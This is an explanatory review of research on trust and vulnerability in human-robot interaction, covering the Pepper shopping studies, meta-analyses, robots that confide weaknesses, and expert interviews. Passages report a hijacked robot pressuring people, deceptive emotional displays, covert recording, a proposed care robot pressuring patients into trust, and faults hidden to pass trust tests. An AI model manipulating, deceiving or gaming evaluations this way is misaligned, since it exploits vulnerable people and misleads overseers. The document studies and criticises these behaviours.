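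### Is vulnerability a precondition?

In both studies, people who felt vulnerable trusted Pepper less. In the follow-up, trust was highest among people who said they had not felt vulnerable at all. Neither result is what one would expect if feeling vulnerable were a precondition of trust.

Hannibal's theory could still be right, because the studies did not quite measure what it is about. The MDMT measures how trustworthy a robot seems, not whether a person has accepted vulnerability to it. The participants also reported their feelings after Pepper had let them down. Discomfort at that point is a reaction to disappointment, but the theory treats vulnerability as a precondition, which must be present before a person trusts.

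People might also be vulnerable without feeling it. *Trust as a Solution to Human Vulnerability*, a paper on the ethics of care robots, distinguishes subjective vulnerability, which depends on how people see themselves, from the objective fact that practically everyone is vulnerable. The participants who answered no may still have been vulnerable in the objective sense. But Hannibal holds that people who trust are aware of their vulnerability, so she cannot explain their answers this way without giving up part of her account.

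The researchers made one prediction from the theory. They reasoned that if vulnerability is a precondition for trust, it should influence trust in every scenario, while the ratings of people who do not feel vulnerable should depend more on the scenario's details. They combined the data from both studies and looked only at people who had not felt vulnerable. Among them, the scenarios differed significantly on four scores, compared with two when the researchers included everyone. They took this as a sign of a relation between vulnerability and trust, but not as confirmation of the theory.

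A simpler explanation for some of the differences between scenarios could be the change of wording. In the first study, "no" meant that a person had not felt vulnerable, but in the follow-up it meant that they had felt no negative emotions. People who had felt no negative emotions would naturally give higher ratings, and they were all in the video version of the privacy scenario. The researchers also did not report the same test for people who had felt vulnerable, which they would need for the comparison.

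Even the link between vulnerability and low trust may come partly from how researchers measure them. In *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026), one of the trust questionnaires includes the statement that the robot's movements "made me feel uneasy". On such a scale, discomfort is low trust by definition. The MDMT avoids this problem, but its second version, used in *Intent-Handover* (2025), has a similar one because it counts benevolence, the robot's apparent intent to act in the user's interest, as a dimension of trust. Hannibal and her colleagues used the older version, which at least kept benevolence separate.

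A larger set of experiments is also inconclusive. McKenna and colleagues combined 21 studies from 2011 to mid-2020 and calculated 36 effect sizes, each comparing trust under two conditions, such as exercising with a robot or with a tablet. After they removed four outliers, the average effect was 0.33 standard deviations. They also sorted the studies into four categories of vulnerability. The effect was 0.49 when people relied on a robot without knowing how competent it was, 0.26 when it asked for personal information, 0.26 in economic games and 0.13 when people were near a large, heavy robot.

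Only the first of these figures was significantly above zero, and McKenna and colleagues conclude that designers should concentrate on performance. But the categories did not differ significantly from one another (p = 0.53), and the figure for heavy robots came from only three effect sizes. Two of the researchers also assigned the categories themselves, by reading about each experiment. The analysis indicates in which situations changes to a robot raised trust, but not whether anyone felt vulnerable. Hannibal and her colleagues did ask people about feeling vulnerable, although their question had problems.

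### When mistakes cost nothing

The shoppers did not own the clothes or pay for them, and they met Pepper once, on a screen. Hannibal and her colleagues acknowledge the small samples, the missing control group and the lack of physical contact. They defend the low stakes by noting that many experiments on trust use games, which add competition, and that ethics committees rightly limit how much danger researchers can create. They also argue that people will mostly meet robots in ordinary situations, where small uncertainties can still leave them feeling exposed. They cite evidence that videos can adequately replace meeting a robot, and suggest that an in-person study might find stronger effects.

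Their defence is partly convincing, because some of the harm in the fictional shop was real. A non-binary participant wrote that Pepper's comment on the chosen clothes "made me uncomfortable and sad". But the missing discount cost nobody anything. Hannibal holds that trust requires a risk of harm, and it is doubtful that the economy scenario contained one.

In a German dissertation, Steffen Hösterey makes a related criticism of automation research. He points out that in many studies errors had no consequences for the participants, which left out the vulnerability that definitions of trust require. He built a virtual-reality test in which people work at different heights and can fall. The height did not change how much trust they reported, but it affected how well trust explained their behaviour. Answers to a single question about trust helped explain the link between the system's reliability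 and what people did, but only when they risked falling. Other trust measures did not help explain it even then.

Chancey and colleagues (2017) had found something similar with a much milder threat. They told some participants that poor performance would make the experiment longer without extra pay. In this group alone, trust helped to explain whether people complied with the automation. Both results support Hannibal's view that vulnerability matters to trust, arguably better than her own surveys do. They also suggest that the MDMT ratings may not predict how shoppers would behave with money at stake.

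In a newer in-person experiment, which the researchers describe in Fortune (2026), 50 people talked and made decisions with Pepper, which sometimes gave sound advice and sometimes interrupted or pushed illogical suggestions. People became more suspicious when the robot made errors, especially if it was expressive. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, the researchers also recorded brain activity, the hormone oxytocin and how often people changed a decision to match Pepper's suggestion. They could therefore compare good and bad behaviour by the same robot, and what people said about trust with what they did.

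Hannibal and her colleagues planned an in-person study in a clothes shop, with and without a privacy breach by the robot, Pepper. This could show whether the breach itself makes people feel vulnerable and lowers their trust. To find out whether vulnerability is a precondition for trust, they would also have to vary what shoppers have at stake before any breach.

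## Whether robots can be vulnerable, and what follows for design

In the shopping studies, Hannibal and her colleagues asked only how the customers felt. In her next study, she asked whether the robot itself could be vulnerable. The obvious objection is that if vulnerability is openness to physical or emotional harm, it is hard to see what could harm a machine that has no experiences.

Hannibal accepts that people experience their own vulnerability, whereas a robot's builders and users ascribe vulnerability to it. But she thinks a robot can still be called exposed, because damage, faults and attacks can stop it from working properly. How exposed it is depends on where it is and who is nearby, so a robot that works well in a laboratory may be vulnerable in a care home.

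Calling a robot vulnerable is a loose use of the word. In this respect, a robot is somewhere between a person and Coeckelbergh's bridge. Unlike the bridge, it moves around and runs into hazards, but if it breaks, its owner bears the loss.

A robot's weaknesses can also put people in danger. In a proof-of-concept study, Wolfert and colleagues (2020) showed that someone who took control of a social robot could use it to put social pressure on people. In response, some people gave access to guarded spaces, shared personal information or entered unsafe situations.

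### Vulnerability mirrors

Coeckelbergh (2010) gives a reason for wanting robots to seem vulnerable. He argues that people feel empathy for one another partly because each recognises that the other can be harmed. He calls people each other's "vulnerability mirrors" and thinks that nobody could empathise with an invulnerable god or machine. A robot that mirrored human vulnerability might therefore become a companion. He adds that this explains how such companionship is possible but doesn't settle whether it is desirable.

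Hannibal adopts the idea but does not require a robot's vulnerabilities to match a person's, so a worn battery or a blind spot could count. This suits real robots better, but it weakens Coeckelbergh's argument, in which empathy depends on seeing the other as "like me". People may see something of themselves in a robot that falls downstairs, but probably less in one with a software fault.

There is some evidence that flaws can make robots more appealing. Mirnig and colleagues (2017) connected this appeal with the pratfall effect, in which people find someone more approachable after a blunder. However, people may like a flawed robot without trusting it.

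### Robots that talk about their weaknesses

Whereas McKenna and colleagues classified experiments by what the person risked, other researchers have presented the robot as vulnerable by having it talk about its failings. In *Tell Me More* (2016), Martelaro, Nneji and colleagues had 61 high-school students spend about 15 minutes building an electronic circuit with a robot tutor. The tutor told about half of them things such as "Sometimes I get lonely. I don't have many friends." It gave the others neutral facts about its hardware. Students who heard the confessions rated their trust in the robot at 6.1 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.4 for the others (p = 0.03), and felt more companionship with it.

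The result depends on how the researchers measured trust. They began with ten questions about the robot's ability, integrity and benevolence, and found no effect. Answers to most of the questions clustered at the top of the scale, so they kept only three questions and then found a difference. One of the three was whether the robot "displayed a warm and caring attitude". A robot that talks about its feelings may well seem warmer without anyone relying on it more. Martelaro and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had validated the short scale, and that they never asked students whether the robot seemed vulnerable.

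In *The Ripple Effects of Vulnerability*, Sebo, Traeger and colleagues (2018) studied how a robot's remarks affect the way people treat each other. Thirty-five teams, each with three people and a small humanoid robot, played 30 rounds of a railway-building game. The researchers rigged the game so that every player, including the robot, made two mistakes that cost the team a round. After each round, the robot offered either an apology, personal story or joke, or a neutral fact such as the number of rounds left.

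With the vulnerable robot, players explained their own mistakes 71% of the time, compared with 51% with the neutral one. Consoling a teammate rose from 13% to 20%, and shared laughter from 19% to 31%. But these three were the only significant differences among 16 behaviours between teammates, each with a p-value of about 0.04, and a survey found no difference in how safe people felt in their team. The neutral robot may also have made things worse, since one participant said that its constant counting "really stressed me out".

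Traeger and colleagues (2020) dealt with this last problem in *Vulnerable Robots Positively Shape Human Conversational Dynamics in a Human-Robot Team* by adding groups whose robot said nothing after each round. Across 51 groups, people with a vulnerable robot talked substantially more with each other than people in the other groups. They also shared the conversation somewhat more equally and viewed their group more positively. According to Scientific American, these robots also told jokes, so humour may explain part of the effect.

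The effect of a robot blaming itself is less clear. Kaniarasu and Steinfeld (2014), in *Effects of blame on trust in human robot interaction*, compared robots that blamed the user, themselves or the whole team for an error. Hannibal reports that self-blame made a robot seem less trustworthy, perhaps because people think badly of those who constantly apologise. Sebo and colleagues cite the same experiment as showing that self-blame increased trust, compared with blaming the user or the team. Both could be right if self-blame reduces trust in a robot, but by less than blaming others does. van der Hoorn, Neerincx and de Graaf (2021) also found that people rated a robot more positively when it blamed itself for a joint failure than when it blamed them.

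Children may respond differently when a robot discloses things about itself. In *On sharing and caring*, they trusted a robot more when it asked them questions. When it disclosed things about itself, they thought it less able to see things from their emotional point of view.

Hannibal complains that none of the studies she reviewed defines vulnerability. This is not quite fair to Sebo and colleagues, who define an expression of vulnerability as a message about oneself that puts the speaker at interpersonal risk. But a robot's apology does not meet this definition, because a robot does not care what its teammates think of it and so takes no such risk.

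Her stronger criticism is that these experiments reduce vulnerability to what the robot says. A robot can say that it worries about running out of memory when it has plenty. Martelaro and colleagues noticed that their students were building circuits directly on the robot's body, which may have made it seem vulnerable whatever it said. They suggested that future researchers could put a robot in a position where it needs help, which is close to what Hannibal has in mind.

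### What eight experts said

To find out how robots are exposed in practice, Hannibal interviewed eight experts between December 2019 and June 2020. Each had to meet at least one of three criteria: a background in robotics, experience in HRI or an interest in trust. They included Alan Wagner, who had replaced vulnerability with risk in his own definition of trust, and Marc Hanheide, who had tested robots in public places. All eight came from or worked in Europe or North America.

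Each interview took 30 to 40 minutes. Hannibal asked when a robot could be vulnerable, which vulnerabilities mattered most and who would suffer if nobody dealt with them. She deliberately did not define the word, because she wanted to see whether the experts could make sense of it. She then labelled passages in the transcripts with the experts' own words, grouped the labels into 13 categories and sorted these into four themes:

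| Theme | Category | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | Mechanical | Sensors are fragile and batteries age |
| | Sensory | A care-home robot fell because it did not see the stairs in time |
| | Functional | A cable fails and the robot breaks down |
| | Security | A hacker sends a robot arm out of control |
| Processing | Understanding | A robot has no concepts for making sense of the unexpected |
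| | Learning | A robot picks up bad behaviour because it cannot judge what is worth learning |
| | Decision-making | A robot acts on incomplete information |
| People | Obstacle | People move chairs into a robot's path |
| | Perspective-taking | Striped tape around building work warns people but not robots |
| | Malicious | People kick robots, and workers sabotage them |
| Setting | Infrastructure | A robot needs "ten engineers standing around" |
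| | Environment | A corridor is too narrow for the robot |
| | Time | People provoke a robot most when it is new to them |

One accident shows how the categories overlap. A robot in a museum drove into a hole that workers had made in the floor. It failed to detect the signs of building work and could not have understood them, and the people who put up the signs had thought only of human visitors. No single part of the robot explains the fall, so the accident is better evidence than the list for Hannibal's claim that vulnerability depends on the situation.

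Hannibal coded the interviews alone, so nobody checked whether a second reader would find the same categories. She defends the categories partly by noting that they match earlier work on robot failures and cybersecurity, but she had also used that work to choose the labels, so some agreement is unsurprising. She reports that the analysis had stopped producing new categories, although she would have liked another five to ten interviews.

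Some experts doubted that "vulnerable" was the right word. Wagner thought it implied a will or intentions. Birgit Graf, who works on service robots, found it "so human" and preferred "situations where the robot could run into problems". Her phrase fits most of the listed categories as well as "vulnerable" does. Some categories also describe dangers to people, since a robot that learns the wrong thing may injure someone without being damaged itself. Hannibal leaves open whether the concept will be useful for robots.

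The best case for calling robots vulnerable may be a soft robot skin that Michael Zillich described. If something punctures the skin, the robot can no longer move. "Failure" would be a poor word for this, because the designers deliberately made the robot easier to disable so that it is less likely to hurt anyone.

### Malicious people and mutual trust

Hannibal was surprised by how much the experts talked about malicious people. They described people kicking, pushing and hitting robots, workers sabotaging robots that might outperform them, and users provoking a learning robot until it picked up something inappropriate. Paul Robinette described a game of capture the flag on open water in which human players could control the robot through its safety programming. They steered into slightly unsafe positions because they knew that the robot would avoid them.

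People were the second most common theme, with 57 coded passages by Hannibal and Weiss's count. The count includes people who only move furniture, and it measures what eight experts talked about, not how often people attack robots. Malice matters to Hannibal mainly because it affects trust. People who trust each other normally expect the other to recognise their vulnerability and not take advantage of it, but robots cannot count on this. She and Weiss therefore argue that when a shared task depends on mutual trust, researchers should also ask whether robots can trust people.

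Robots cannot trust under Hannibal's definition, because it requires trust to be voluntary and, as she points out, robots have no choice about whether to take part in an interaction. A robot can, however, estimate how reliable a person is. Vinanzi and colleagues built a system that does this using a memory of past encounters and a model of what the other party knows or intends. They found that joint performance improved when the robot could monitor its partner and take over if necessary. Estimating reliability is closer to calculating Coleman's p, the probability that the other party will prove trustworthy, than to accepting vulnerability.

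In *Does human-robot trust need reciprocity?*, Zonca and Sciutti (2021) argue that people's trust in a robot may depend partly on the trust it shows in them. They describe an experiment in which a participant and the humanoid robot iCub both made perceptual judgements and signalled how much they trusted each other. The robot's judgements were extremely accurate, but the researchers varied how much trust it expressed.

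When iCub showed high trust in the participants, they did not learn from the robot, because they took its trust as a sign of incompetence. But they were unwilling to reveal their distrust if they expected to work with it again. Reciprocity seems to have affected what people showed the robot more than what they believed about it. Zonca and Sciutti call research on the question "still very limited".

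They also suggest that a care robot might stop trusting a patient who does not trust it. The patient might then feel they had broken a social norm and start trusting the robot, which could benefit the patient. This fits badly with Hannibal's theory, because a patient who needs the robot's help and gives in to its displeasure has not freely accepted anything.

### Deception

A robot that claims to be lonely raises a similar worry about manipulation. Sherry Turkle (2011), who studied for years how children and elderly people respond to companion robots, warned that they may offer "the illusion of companionship without the demands of friendship". Hannibal finds this outlook too gloomy because, in her view, trust needs vulnerability and research should not treat vulnerability only as a danger. But Turkle could accept this and still object to machines that exploit vulnerability.

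Philosophers disagree about whether a robot's displays of emotion are deceptive. Sharkey and Sharkey (2020) argue that a robot can deceive people even if nobody intends it to, and that this is wrong when it causes harm, for example by leading people to rely on it for care it cannot give. Danaher (2020) does not think these displays are best understood as deception. He is more concerned about robots that hide what they can do, such as one that looks away while still recording, which he calls betrayal.

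Martelaro and colleagues' experiment raises concerns for both sides. When the robot tutor said it had few friends, one student answered, "I don't have many friends either". Another felt safe because the robot "wasn't going on national television". But a researcher was controlling the robot from another room, and the team later transcribed the recordings. The students had signed consent forms, but a company could use a lonely-sounding robot to get customers to confide in it in the same way.

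A more honest robot would disclose only weaknesses it really has. Graf wanted robots to be "self-explainable", and Hanheide's team used virtual-reality glasses to show people what a robot perceives. Hannibal's categories could help designers decide what to disclose. But people may trust an honest robot less. In a study by Martelaro and colleagues, one robot said that it sometimes worried about running out of memory, while a neutral one stated that its memory module was 2 kilobytes. Students trusted the first robot more.

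### Taking the theory to engineers

Hannibal planned to turn her findings into a chart that engineers could use to design trustworthy robots. She gave this up because her research tested relations between concepts and did not identify features to build. Instead, she and Patrícia Alves-Oliveira, a researcher with design experience, made a set of cards. The front of each card defined one element of trust, such as vulnerability or evidence, and the back had two questions.

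In August 2021 they tried the cards online with five engineers from the Trust Robots Doctoral College, where Hannibal was also a student. The engineers worked in two groups on a problem much like the airport example. A person in a hurry had to reach a certain place, and each group planned an algorithm that would make the person trust a robot to lead the way. They did this first without the cards, then again with the cards and a similar story.

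The engineers said the cards helped them question their assumptions and understand what trust meant in this setting. Some seemed to want help implementing the ideas, which the cards did not offer. Hannibal concluded that the cards are useful early in the engineering process, when people are defining the problem.

The workshop was only a pilot, and it gathered opinions about the cards rather than evidence that they lead to better robots. Both groups used the cards on their second attempt, so practice could explain any improvement. The participants were also in a doctoral programme about trust in robots, which probably made them more receptive to the cards than most engineers would be.

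Hannibal also thinks that her theory can help engineers test robots once they have built them. If trust requires risk, uncertainty and vulnerability, then a scenario for testing trust must include all three. To test the airport robot, engineers would need to recruit travellers who have a flight to catch and do not know the way. The shopping scenario with the missing discount would probably not include all three conditions.

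Hannibal did not try this kind of test. She would judge the robot by whether people perceive it as trustworthy, so a robot that hides its faults or pretends to be lonely might pass. Engineers would also need to check how often the robot finds the right gate.
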